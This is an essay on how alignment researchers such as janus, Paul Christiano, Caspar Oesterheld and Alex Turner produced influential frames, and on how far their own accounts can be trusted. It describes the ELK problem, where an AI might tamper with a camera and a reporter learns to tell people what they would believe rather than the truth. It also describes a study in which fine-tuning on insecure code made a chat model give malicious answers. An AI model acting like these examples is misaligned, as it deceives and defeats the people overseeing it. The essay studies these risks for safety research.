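Much of what is known about the early period comes from someone who lived in the same group house as janus in the summer of 2023 and later wrote a preface to a printed collection of janus's posts. In this account, janus was an amateur optics researcher who studied interference patterns in light until the summer of 2020, when an old school friend introduced them to GPT-3. They spent hundreds of hours on it, first through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on the model, and later through OpenAI's programming interface. They also built Loom, a program that uses the model to generate several continuations of a text and lets the user choose which to extend.

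The housemate wasn't there in 2020 and was repeating what janus had told them three years later. The preface is also openly admiring and presents janus's career as a lesson in hands-on research. It therefore doesn't independently confirm janus's story, although it adds details that janus left out, such as the optics. Someone used to deriving patterns of light from physical laws might well find it natural to compare a language model to physics, but that is a guess.

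*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) is better evidence because its date is fixed at February 2021. It described GPT-3 and similar models as "multiverse generators" and applied the same framework to human imagination and to reading and writing fiction. The preface credits this idea to janus and speaks of janus as one person, but a participant in the discussion of "Simulators" said that janus was two people and gave the first names of Reynolds and McDonell. If the participant was right, the usual picture of a lone explorer needs some correction.

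In the workshop version of the paper, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) present an approach to writing with GPT-3 that they learned over several months of testing and designing interfaces. The work therefore dates back to 2020, which fits janus's statement that the ideas were about two years old when the post came out. The housemate thinks the multiverse idea helped inspire Loom. Judging by the workshop paper, testing interfaces also shaped the ideas, so the tool and the frame probably developed together.

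The 2021 paper already treats the model as something that can produce many different worlds from one text, but it is about helping people write. "Simulators" applied the idea to alignment. Essays on janus's website, generative.ink, came in between. In one, janus got GPT-3 to beat OpenAI's published results by writing prompts that resembled a running computer program, so that the correct output was the most likely continuation. Each prompt gave a result within seconds, so this was a kind of practice with very quick feedback. But janus was practising how to prompt a model, and nobody was correcting their frames.

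Time spent with language models was not enough by itself. Janus had played with much weaker ones around 2015, after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a popular tutorial on them, and had enjoyed their garbled imitations of Shakespeare. But janus didn't think to ask what would happen if the predictions kept improving, which they call a "huge mistake". A few months before "Simulators" appeared, janus asked Karpathy whether he had thought about it at the time, and he said no. The question was hard to miss once GPT-3 came out, and janus happened to have a friend who showed it to them within months of its release. Nobody has counted the other people who spent hundreds of hours on AI Dungeon and never wrote anything about it that researchers read.

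### Other heavy users of GPT-3

Janus says in the post that they share "a peculiar model overlap" with Gwern and nostalgebraist, two other pseudonymous writers, and attributes it to intensive first-hand experience with language models. If the three reached the same view separately, that would be good evidence that such experience produces it.

The overlap Janus refers to is limited to a complaint all three had made about how researchers tested GPT-3. OpenAI's paper on the model concentrated on its scores in question-and-answer tests, which the three thought badly understated what it could do. Nostalgebraist compared this to finding a superintelligent alien and reporting only its IQ, measured while it was drunk and playing eight games of chess.

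They agreed less about what the model was. Gwern had remarked that long-term users of GPT come to see it as an agent whose only interest is in playing roles. Janus thought this was as unnatural as seeing physics as an agent that only cares about evolving the universe correctly. Janus later talked to Gwern and decided that his view was subtler than the remark suggested. Still, the two had similar experience and had seen the same behaviour, but Gwern described it using the concept of an agent while Janus was trying to get rid of that concept. The three also read and cited each other, so even their agreement wasn't independent.

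Other people had parts of the frame with far fewer hours of use than janus. Shortly after GPT-3's release, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that it was less like an agent than like a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or an engine that can drive them. This is close to the distinction between simulator and simulacra that janus published two years later. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became known for arguing that the company's LaMDA model was a person, described it as a system for generating chatbots. Janus also acknowledges that people often spoke casually of such models as "simulating" people or websites, but had not previously seen anyone treat simulators as a general type of AI that ordinary machine learning could produce.

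Nostalgebraist's own account is the best evidence of what experience does and doesn't provide. Long use had given them the same material as janus, but not the frame. In a review of "Simulators", they wrote that they had already known all the facts it relies on. When somebody described GPT as an agent trying to maximise something, it had sounded wrong to them, and they could argue against that particular claim, but they had not seen that many of these claims shared one mistake.

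### Obvious, wrong or useful

LessWrong's review of 2022 posts produced an unusually full discussion of "Simulators" in late 2023 and early 2024. RobertM (2023), in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, listed it third among the nominated posts. By the final vote it had dropped to 15th of the 161 posts with a positive score, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. The critical reviews may have changed some minds, or different people may have voted. It still did very well, given that users published 5,330 posts that year. "Mysteries of mode collapse", another 2022 post by janus, came 97th.

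Nostalgebraist's first reaction to "Simulators" was "well, yeah, duh". They changed their mind when they noticed how much easier the name made it to think and argue. Where they had once needed several steps to reply to someone, they could now just say that the person wasn't thinking of GPT as a simulator. But they were puzzled that people kept agreeing with this reply and then making the same mistakes.

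One of the people closest to the problem thought at first that "Simulators" said nothing new. Experience seems to have made its content look too obvious to be worth stating. Some readers with less experience were impressed at once. The LessWrong moderator who selected the post for promotion wrote that they felt less confused about language models after reading it, and another reader said it first interested them in alignment. This is some evidence against the idea that immersion is what matters, because if it were, the people closest to a problem should see a frame's value first.

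Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the core thesis was wrong. He took a simulator to be something that predicts a system by working out how it changes from one moment to the next and then stepping it forward, and he doubted that GPT-4 works this way inside. He drew on Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a hash function scrambles a message into a string of characters in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a web page shows the scrambled string first and the original message after it. The writer started with the message, scrambled it, and pasted the two in the opposite order. A perfect predictor would have to unscramble the string, which the writer never did and could not have done, so simulating the writer would not help.

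Habryka had also seen readers draw bad conclusions from the post. Some were sure that language models could never exceed human ability because they only simulate humans, and others were sure that developers could safely make the models as large as they liked. The first conclusion contradicts the post, in which janus argues that something able to predict everyone is more formidable than any person it predicts. But janus's main example was poor. They claimed that the Decision Transformer system had reached top performance after learning from random behaviour. A commenter who had run such experiments reported that the system performed only 4% as well with random data alone as it did with expert data. The second conclusion is closer to what janus wrote about training and incentives, if a reader forgets the condition about inner alignment.

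Zack M. Davis replied that Habryka had missed the point. He agreed that the models are predictors and probably don't step a simulation forward internally, and he allowed that janus should perhaps have chosen another word. His main point was that training on prediction makes it possible to copy intelligence from data, which would have sounded absurd in 2014, and that the result was none of Bostrom's types. Habryka answered that he was happy to speak of prediction, but that most of the post's sentences stop making sense without the idea of a simulation that moves forward in time.

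Charlie Steiner, another participant, offered a reading that deals with much of this. In it, the text is what is being simulated, and each step of the simulation adds one token. The frame doesn't address how the network chooses that token. Habryka objected that almost anything would then be a simulator, including AlphaZero, a game-playing program that looks ahead move by move. Steiner pointed out that AlphaZero can't take the first 20 moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and continue in his style, because it was trained to win, not to imitate anyone. He also conceded that the frame is no more accurate than thinking directly about next-token prediction. Its advantage is that it compresses several ideas into one, which lets people think larger thoughts at once.

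On that reading, Habryka's criticism doesn't refute the post, but the post explains much less about how the models work than many readers believed. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disliked it for this reason. He argued that saying GPT-4 was simulating someone who would write a particular text does little to explain why GPT-4 wrote it. He worried that talk of simulacra gives people a false sense of understanding, though he credited janus with pointing out how wrong earlier speculation about oracles and agents had been.

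In their own review, Janus agreed with the people who found the post obvious, writing that it "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things" and that readers who found it controversial had usually misunderstood it. Janus was glad that the post gave people words, but was sometimes frustrated when asked to defend it, since it described how they had thought two years earlier. They wrote that they would have "failed abysmally" if it turned out to be their most significant contribution to alignment. According to *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, this self-review won a $100 prize and Turner's critical review won $50.

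### After the arrival of chatbots

ChatGPT appeared less than three months after the post. Companies had found that a base model's knowledge is hard to use, because a user has to invent a document whose most likely continuation is what they want. The housemate recalls that even GPT-4's base model was difficult to keep in the role of a helpful assistant. Developers therefore train chatbots further by rewarding replies that people prefer, which produces one fairly stable character.

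How much of the simulator view still applies depends partly on how hard developers push. Janus discussed this in the comments on the post, using a mathematical result about training with a penalty for straying from the base model. If π₀(*x*) is the base model's probability of giving the reply *x*, *r*(*x*) is the reward for that reply and β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to

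π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β).

When β is 1, this has the same form as updating a belief on evidence. In that case, the trained model is still a simulator, conditioned on text that earns reward.

Suppose the base model gives a blunt reply 99% of the time and a polite one 1% of the time, and the polite reply earns one more unit of reward. With β at 1, the probability of the polite reply rises to only about 2.7%. With β at 0.1, it rises to about 99.6%. Janus noted that Anthropic had used a β of around 0.001, which amounts to counting the same evidence a thousand times. Janus also noted that developers stop training well before it reaches the optimum. The formula therefore gives little assurance about real chatbots.

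The argument about incentives is weaker still for these systems. Janus reasoned that training doesn't reward GPT-3 for the consequences of its output, because the model never generates text during training. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, has the model generate text and rewards it according to the result. A chatbot trained this way could learn to act for the sake of later effects, so the reassuring part of the 2022 argument doesn't apply to it.

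The distinction between a network and the characters it produces has lasted better. Davis used it when he called the assistant that users meet in Claude or ChatGPT a simulacrum and "not 'the AI itself'". Experiments have since given the idea some support. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chat models, to answer programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally bad in both cases, but it suggested a malicious author only in the first. OpenAI researchers later found that they could strengthen or weaken the bad behaviour by adjusting a pattern of internal activity linked to disreputable characters in the original training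 text.

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic proposed a "persona selection" account of chatbots, in which a model learns to produce many characters while learning to predict text, and later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They left open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the assistant character explains, and whether the network has any aims beyond it. Janus had set that second question aside in 2022 by assuming the simulator was inner-aligned. Janus's work has since moved on to the personalities and welfare of chat models.

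## Researchers who describe a method for producing ideas

Paul Christiano describes a procedure that he could run again to get another frame, which neither Hubinger nor janus does. When Filan (2021) interviewed him on AXRP, Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He had a PhD in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data, and had previously run OpenAI's language model alignment team.

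In 2021 Christiano described his research as alternating between thinking of a way to train an AI and thinking of a plausible story in which that training produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough for him to reject the training method, even if the events in it are unlikely, as long as it is consistent with what he knows about the world.

Theoretical computer scientists often judge an algorithm by how it handles the worst possible input, and Christiano borrows this standard for alignment. He does so mainly because he fears that methods that work on AI of roughly human ability may break down soon after AI passes that level, leaving too little time to develop new ones. The standard also speeds up his work, because he can usually think of one way for a method to fail much sooner than anyone can find out how real networks behave. He can therefore try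 and discard many ideas without running an experiment, and he gets quicker correction than is usual in conceptual research.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, present the routine as a game between a "builder", who proposes solutions, and a "breaker", who looks for cases in which they fail. One person can play both parts. A round has five steps:

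1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a situation in which it might fail.
3. The builder says what the model ought to learn in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a bad model that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's situation is implausible, for instance by asking for details until two of them conflict.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another case. Otherwise the builder has to find another method.

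Christiano once applied the fifth step to a story of his own. He had imagined an AI that predicts the world by simulating it in complete physical detail, then noticed that this is impossible because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate. He changed the story to an AI that mixes detailed physics with shortcuts, and the new version raised the original difficulty again.

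The report's running example is the SmartVault, a building full of machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. The AI then carries out whichever plan leads to footage that people like. Some plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must also have predicted the swap or the tampering, but the footage looks fine. Christiano and his co-authors want to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

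The builder starts by proposing to train the reporter on easy situations, in which people can be sure of the right answer, and hoping that it stays honest in harder ones. The breaker asks what would happen if the predictor and the people understood the world in different terms. The builder would like the reporter to translate the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The breaker points out that it could instead learn to work out what a person watching the footage would believe. If *T* is the translator's answer and *H* the answer of this "human simulator", then

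*T*(*s*) = *H*(*s*) for every training situation *s*,

because people were right about all of those situations. The two reporters get identical marks, just as the exit-seeking and arrow-seeking networks did in Hubinger's mazes. They differ only when nobody watching could detect the tampering, which is when an honest answer matters.

The builder then revises the proposal so that one person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person, the observer. The operator supplies the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies the observer's beliefs now gets this case wrong, so the breaker's first objection no longer works.

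The breaker replies with an improved version of the bad reporter, which reasons as a person would but checks every one of the 100 flaws. It does as well as the translator in training because people thought of every trick in the data. It would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder next gives people AI assistants to extend their understanding, and the breaker answers that training a network may produce knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow. The builder then lets people adopt whatever picture of the world predicts best, but that picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this last obstacle "ontology identification", and much of their research at the time focused on it.

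### Whether the routine produced the frame

The rounds removed the easier difficulties one by one and left an obstacle precise enough for other people to work on. Christiano does this deliberately. When he has many stories of failure and no new proposals, he tries to combine the stories into one explanation of why the problem might be unsolvable. He notes that early cryptographers also began with informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security.

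But Christiano and his co-authors write that many researchers had raised similar problems over the previous ten years, and they claim only to have discussed this one more precisely. The routine seems to have helped them describe a known problem more precisely, roughly as the 2018 summer group did with optimization daemons.

The routine also offers little help with the inventive step. When every proposal has failed, Christiano tries to think of a new one, and he finds it useful to look at why the others failed. The builder can learn from this what a new idea must achieve, but not how to come up with one. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later post about the routine, says it is to an extent "just the ordinary philosophical method", although its author found the explicit version clarifying. If that's right, many people already use the routine, and it can't by itself explain why Christiano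 has had more influential ideas than most of them.

People also have to choose the game's starting point. One critic objected that assuming a speculative danger can rule out the most promising solutions at the outset, and that doing this repeatedly leads researchers somewhere very strange. A builder could avoid the worst-case standard by arguing that a method will *probably* work, but somebody would still have to decide which standard to use. A reader who greatly admired Christiano's description of the routine noticed that Christiano relies on his own judgment at several points, such as when he decides whether a story is plausible.

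Christiano thinks practice improves part of this judgment, because theorists learn which vague stories to trust by repeatedly making such stories precise. This is close to deliberate practice, but it trains the skill of finding faults. He is modest about the rest. He described his own progress over ten years as partly rediscovering things other people already knew, and he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were on the way.

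### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes to outsiders for taking the role of builder. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a major purpose was to help people understand its methodology and the "game" it was playing. A proposal that survived every counterexample published so far would earn $5,000. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or could be defeated only with a new idea.

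The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes. The Center's *ELK prize results* covers the whole contest, which received 197 proposals and cost $274,000. The Center awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, but no $50,000 prizes.

In one of the more ingenious submissions, Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. For example, a thief stealing a diamond might raise a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. The camera would record the screen going up slowly, but would miss it if it went up between two frames. If the thief made ten attempts, each twice as fast as the one before, only the tenth might go unrecorded. The ninth and tenth are almost the same event, so an honest reporter should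 describe them in almost the same way. A human simulator would switch from saying that the diamond was gone to saying that it was safe.

ARC replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small change but can reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers might also change abruptly.

Marks proposed a new way to solve the problem, but he took the reporter, the translator and the human simulator as given. The other strategies ARC described did the same. ARC said that several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, but most explored approaches it had also considered. It had underestimated how similar the entries would be. Its summary covers about 90% of the entries, and none of those replaced the frame.

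The rules explain much of this, because entrants had to propose a training method for a problem that ARC had already defined, although they could also win something for clarifying the problem. Somebody who thought ARC was asking the wrong question had little reason to enter. The contest therefore shows that people can learn to work within a frame in weeks, but it is little evidence of whether they can learn to make one. The overlap between entries suggests that once a problem is well defined, many people can reach the same ideas, so who gets the credit may depend largely on who starts first.

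The contest was not a clean test of teaching either, because it had no comparison group of similar people who worked on the problem without the routine. The winners also included experienced alignment researchers such as Victoria Krakovna and Abram Demski, as well as Carl Shulman, whom Christiano and his co-authors had thanked for discussing the original report with them. They had also thanked Holden Karnofsky, who sent in proposals that ARC judged worth $15,000 but could not receive a prize because he sat on ARC's board. One entrant who had only recently come to AI safety later wrote that most of the value for them had been seeing the routine in action.

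The Alignment Research Center had hoped for significant progress on one open problem by the end of 2022. It later described a different one, how to formalise the presumption of independence, as central to its approach. This presumption is the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

### Oesterheld's three ideas

Caspar Oesterheld works on how AI systems might bargain, cooperate and make decisions. In *How to do conceptual research*, Nguyen (2024) asked him how three of his ideas arose, and their origins were quite different.

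One idea was surrogate goals. If people fear that somebody will extort their AI by threatening what they care about, they could give the AI an additional goal that doesn't matter to them, so that a blackmailer targets that instead. Over two years, Oesterheld had spent the equivalent of six months of full-time work on bargaining between two factions with powerful AI. Much of it went into narrow projects, including one on moral advocacy in China, but on most days he also thought about bargaining in general. The idea came to him while he and a colleague, Tobias Baumann, were talking through the usual arguments. Changing an AI's values to gain an advantage had always looked to Oesterheld like another form of aggression, but this time it occurred to him that a change might be made acceptable to the other side. Oesterheld later worked with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer to find the general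 principle behind what he called "this one weird trick".

Oesterheld thinks the six months mattered because they gave him useful rules of thumb. He believes that nobody can think about a field only at the most general level, and that the narrow projects were partly a way to "pass the time". He also defends going over familiar arguments repeatedly. Most new angles turn out to be wrong, but he would have missed this one if he had refused to do so. That is a plausible reason to persist, though people who never found a useful new angle may have revisited the same arguments just as often.

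Another of his ideas, evidential cooperation in large worlds, took a few hours or perhaps a day to come up with, and the paper took another two years. If the universe is big enough, it may contain many agents who reason much as Oesterheld does but want different things. His decision to take their aims into account would then be evidence that they will take his into account, even though neither can affect the other. The idea followed a call with two people about related questions. He had read a good deal about decision theory and AI but had not researched the subject deeply. The idea seems obvious to him, and his best guess is that he happened to have the right set of thoughts in mind at the same time.

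Decision auctions are the best evidence that a method can produce ideas. Oesterheld began by asking how to build an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the option that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. An existing theory of reasoning resembled a prediction market, in which traders bet on future events, so he read the economics literature on such markets. One paper had a useful mathematical framework but relied on making some choices at random, which didn't suit his agent. He adapted the framework with Conitzer's help. Nguyen warns that this sequence of steps is "highly idealised".

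Nguyen says Oesterheld found the other two ideas "more or less by accident". The idea he found methodically is also the least like a frame, because it solved a problem he could already state in existing terms. A student could ask a precise question, find the nearest literature and change whatever doesn't fit, but it's harder to see how to copy the conversation with Baumann.

Oesterheld was unsure how important research immersion is, by which he meant having a question on his mind outside working hours, as he does for perhaps a quarter of his free evening time. He was not doubting the value of the six months. Chance also affected his choice of field. As a teenager he took a university linear algebra course that, unusually, began with the axioms of set theory. They made him wonder whether a computer could search for all provable theorems, which led him to read about AI.

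### Turner, Pope and shard theory

Alex Turner, who criticised "Simulators" for explaining too little, has written frank reviews of his own research. His first well-known idea was about AI systems causing unwanted side effects. Earlier researchers had measured an AI's impact by how much it changed the state of the world, but Turner measured it by how much an action changes an agent's ability to achieve its goals. A bomb that goes off in an empty desert, for example, changes the world, but hardly anyone would care. Turner remembers having coffee with a friend, going to a library and staring at a whiteboard until he wrote down a new equation. He had already made one flawed attempt at the problem, but he describes no procedure for finding the equation.

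Shard theory came several years later. On this view, a person or a trained AI has many values instead of one fixed goal. Each value is formed by past experience, and different situations activate different values. For instance, people tend to care more about a friend who is in front of them because they learned to care about the friend in that kind of situation. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) collects the posts that set the idea out.

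Turner wrote about the theory's beginnings in 2022, within months of the event. Quintin Pope, a PhD student at Oregon State University, approached him with what Pope called a new alignment paradigm. It had grown from questions such as why neuroscientists don't "wirehead" themselves by directly stimulating their brains' reward systems, when evolution is unlikely to have prepared people for that temptation. In later accounts, Turner writes that he and Pope noticed problems in the older arguments and derived the theory together. Both descriptions could be accurate, but in the earlier one the opening question came from Pope.

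Other people could copy one element of Pope's approach, starting from a working example. He told Filan (2023) that if people want to reproduce a painting without knowing which of its features matter, they should have somebody paint it again. A photograph is more exact but captures only what a camera records, while a second painting may also share the texture or the smell. Similarly, he would like AI to form values through a process as close as possible to the one that forms human values. He thinks earlier theorists relied too much on introspection and on frames that did not predict modern machine learning.

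Turner draws lessons about habits from the same period. He spent years reading textbooks, partly because he felt he had to catch up with thinkers such as Yudkowsky and Christiano before he could contribute. He deferred to high-status people, feared public criticism and stayed with comfortable problems. In 2019 Daniel Filan suggested that he draw up a complete picture of the alignment problem. Turner told himself he should read more papers first, which he now calls a rationalisation.

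Dropping these habits may not have been what led to shard theory. Turner says he recognised his preference for comfortable problems because he had run into Pope, so the encounter seems to have changed the habit. His new attitude did affect what happened next. He put the chance that Pope's idea was a fairly short path to solving alignment at about 5%, and decided to promote it anyway, although he expected to end up looking a little silly.

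Turner also used the mathematics from his reading in a theory of why many different goals would lead an AI to seek power, and his dissertation contains 281 theorems.

Turner does have some habits that resemble training. When he gets stuck, he goes through a list of tactics, records which one worked and tries it sooner the next time. He also asks for concrete examples and separates what people have observed from what they have inferred. In 2022, when he read that dogs are born salivating at the sight of food, he doubted that genes could contain a food detector. After eight minutes of searching, he found that puppies raised only on milk had not salivated when Ivan Pavlov's laboratory first showed them bread or meat. This was a good catch, but he already had shard theory, which led him to suspect that kind of claim.

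### What repeated success can show

Christiano, Oesterheld and Turner have each had several influential ideas, which looks like evidence of skill. It is weaker than it looks, because people who produce many ideas will sometimes succeed repeatedly by chance. Take the invented researcher from earlier, who has 20 ideas, each with a 2.5% chance of becoming influential. The chance of three or more successes is

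1 − 0.975²⁰ − 20(0.025)(0.975¹⁹) − 190(0.025²)(0.975¹⁸) ≈ 1.3%.

In a field of 300 such researchers, about four would have three successes each by chance alone. For a researcher who has 60 ideas of the same quality, the chance of three successes rises to about 19%. Builder-breaker could therefore help a good deal by letting people discard bad ideas faster and so try more ideas, even if the ideas themselves never got any better.

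A researcher's successes also aren't independent. Someone with one well-known idea gets more invitations, better collaborators and more attentive readers. Oesterheld worked with Conitzer on two of the three projects, and all three of his ideas concern neighbouring questions. Immersion in those questions would explain this about as well as a general skill at producing ideas would.

Turner's record is broader. He tired of arguing about shard theory and moved to experiments, and early in 2023 he helped popularise steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. His team began with a small network that guided a mouse through mazes towards cheese, and found a pattern they could subtract to make the mouse ignore the cheese. Dozens of papers built on this work over the next two years. Succeeding again so soon after changing methods is some evidence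 of an ability that isn't tied to one subject, though he was still working on AI alignment among many of the same people.

Turner is less sure that all his successes were good ideas. He wrote in 2024 that his work on side effects had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He sometimes fantasises about retracting one of his papers on power-seeking because it treats the training reward as if it were the AI's goal, which he now believes misleads people. He still considers shard theory broadly correct but wishes he had called it the "shard frame". By his own assessment, he has been better at producing ideas that other researchers take up than ideas that turn out to be right.

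## How far origin accounts can be trusted

Nearly all the evidence about how Hubinger, janus, Christiano, Oesterheld and Turner got their ideas comes from their own accounts. They may be sincere but wrong about what led to an idea. All five also succeeded, which introduces survivorship bias. That needs a separate remedy from misreporting, because even perfectly accurate accounts from these five would give no information about the people who failed.

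### Reports about one's own thinking

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes by which they judge, choose and solve problems. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause, much as a stranger would, and the search feels like introspection.

One of their examples was a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and set it swinging. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he wandered around the room. They typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When he asked how, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described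 picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

Nisbett and Wilson found similar errors in their own experiments. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then asked them to name, for instance, a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

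An experiment by Nisbett and a colleague gives more reason to doubt origin accounts. Women read a long job application in which the experimenters had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and said how each fact had affected their judgments. Outsiders who never saw the application guessed what effect such facts would have. For judgments of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses had one of 0.98. For how much the readers liked her, their correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders were about equally wrong. The readers and the outsiders agreed closely on every judgment.

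Agreement between several origin accounts may mean only that the originators share a theory about where ideas come from. Under Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test, a report shows awareness of a mental process only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. By that standard, "I had been thinking about the problem for years" is weak evidence that the years of thinking led to the idea, because an outsider could have guessed the same explanation.

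Nisbett and Wilson had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledged that their studies could not show that people are never right. Critics later reanalysed the job application experiment and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, such as rental homes, and then described how they had chosen. Their descriptions often matched their choices very well, and did so better than those of informed observers. But people choosing a home weigh features they can see, whereas producing a frame is more like solving Maier's problem, in which an idea has to come to mind.

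### Earlier and more specific reports

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that a report's reliability depends on when and how someone asks for it. In their model, people can report what they have been paying attention to while it remains in short-term memory, which a shift of attention can clear within seconds. They can only infer what they never attended to. Reports are therefore most reliable when people think aloud as they work, or describe a particular episode straight afterwards. In one experiment Ericsson and Simon cite, people said where they would put each card before sorting it, and put it somewhere else on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

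Ericsson and Simon thought that many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review invited guesswork. For example, an experimenter might ask someone why he had accepted more electric shocks than average, when he had never compared himself with the other participants and so had no answer to remember. Ericsson and Simon also complained about delays before the questions, although Nisbett and Wilson said that experimenters had often asked within seconds. Both descriptions could be accurate if the relevant memories last only a few seconds. In Maier's experiment, only people who remembered the solution as coming in a single step failed to mention the hint.

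In a 1937 study, people thought aloud while solving block puzzles. Some reported sudden insights, but the experimenter could always find the steps leading up to them in the record of what they had said. An idea that seems to come from nowhere, as the word "simulator" did to janus, may therefore have developed through steps that its originator never stored in memory. If so, producing such ideas could be more open to practice than it seems to the people who have them, which could weaken Whewell's claim that nobody can learn to have a "happy thought". This still needs testing, since an idea can develop gradually without anybody being able to speed it up.

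Ericsson and Simon's defence of verbal reports applies to few of the origin accounts in alignment, because originators are usually answering a general question about how they got an idea, months or years later. Janus is unusual in having noticed this problem and described the reasons given for choosing the word as "rationalizations".

### Knowing how the story ended

Originators also know that their ideas succeeded. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested how knowing an outcome affects judgment. Students in Israel read a description of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read that one of these outcomes had occurred, a different one for each group, so three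 of the four read something false.

Students who knew no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events, and in all 24 the supposed outcome seemed more likely to students who believed it had happened, by about 11 percentage points on average.

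Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought had mattered. The description mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Another set of students rated the importance of this fact on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.8 if they believed the British had won and 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had. Similarly, an originator who knows that a frame became influential could come to see a conversation as the turning point, even if it seemed unremarkable at the time.

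Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, knowing the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by about 9 points on average. In a related study, people estimated how likely various events were before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, then tried to recall their estimates between two weeks and six months after the trips. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

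Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 papers on the subject, but attempts to replicate the original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful study had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. Both teams repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. The Nixon study is closer to what originators do when they recall their early hopes for an idea, so the failed replication offers only limited reassurance that their recollections are free of hindsight bias.

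### A discovery on tape

In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar compared scientists' memories with recordings of their reasoning. He spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories (during a sabbatical at Stanford in the early 1990s, according to The Transmitter's *In memoriam*). He found that the scientists developed many of their new ideas in weekly laboratory meetings, so he taped the meetings and interviewed the presenters before and after. He collected data on 19 projects.

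At one meeting, a postdoctoral researcher presented a puzzling result about immune cells. He had expected those that cause a heart disease to go to the heart and those that cause a joint disease to go to the joints, but he found both kinds in both places. The head of the laboratory asked what the two kinds had in common. The postdoc answered with an analogy to a colleague's experiment, and others built on it. Everyone had previously assumed a single mechanism, but by the end they had concluded that one mechanism lets the cells into an organ and another starts the disease there. The group had split one concept into two, much as Hubinger and his co-authors separated inner from outer alignment.

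One week, one month, three months and nine months after the discovery, Dunbar asked the postdoc how it had come about. The postdoc never recalled the analogies, or that the group had worked it out together. Dunbar also found that many key steps never got into laboratory notebooks, so the notebooks could not have filled the gap. He compares these steps to scaffolding that scientists take down once the new idea can stand without it.

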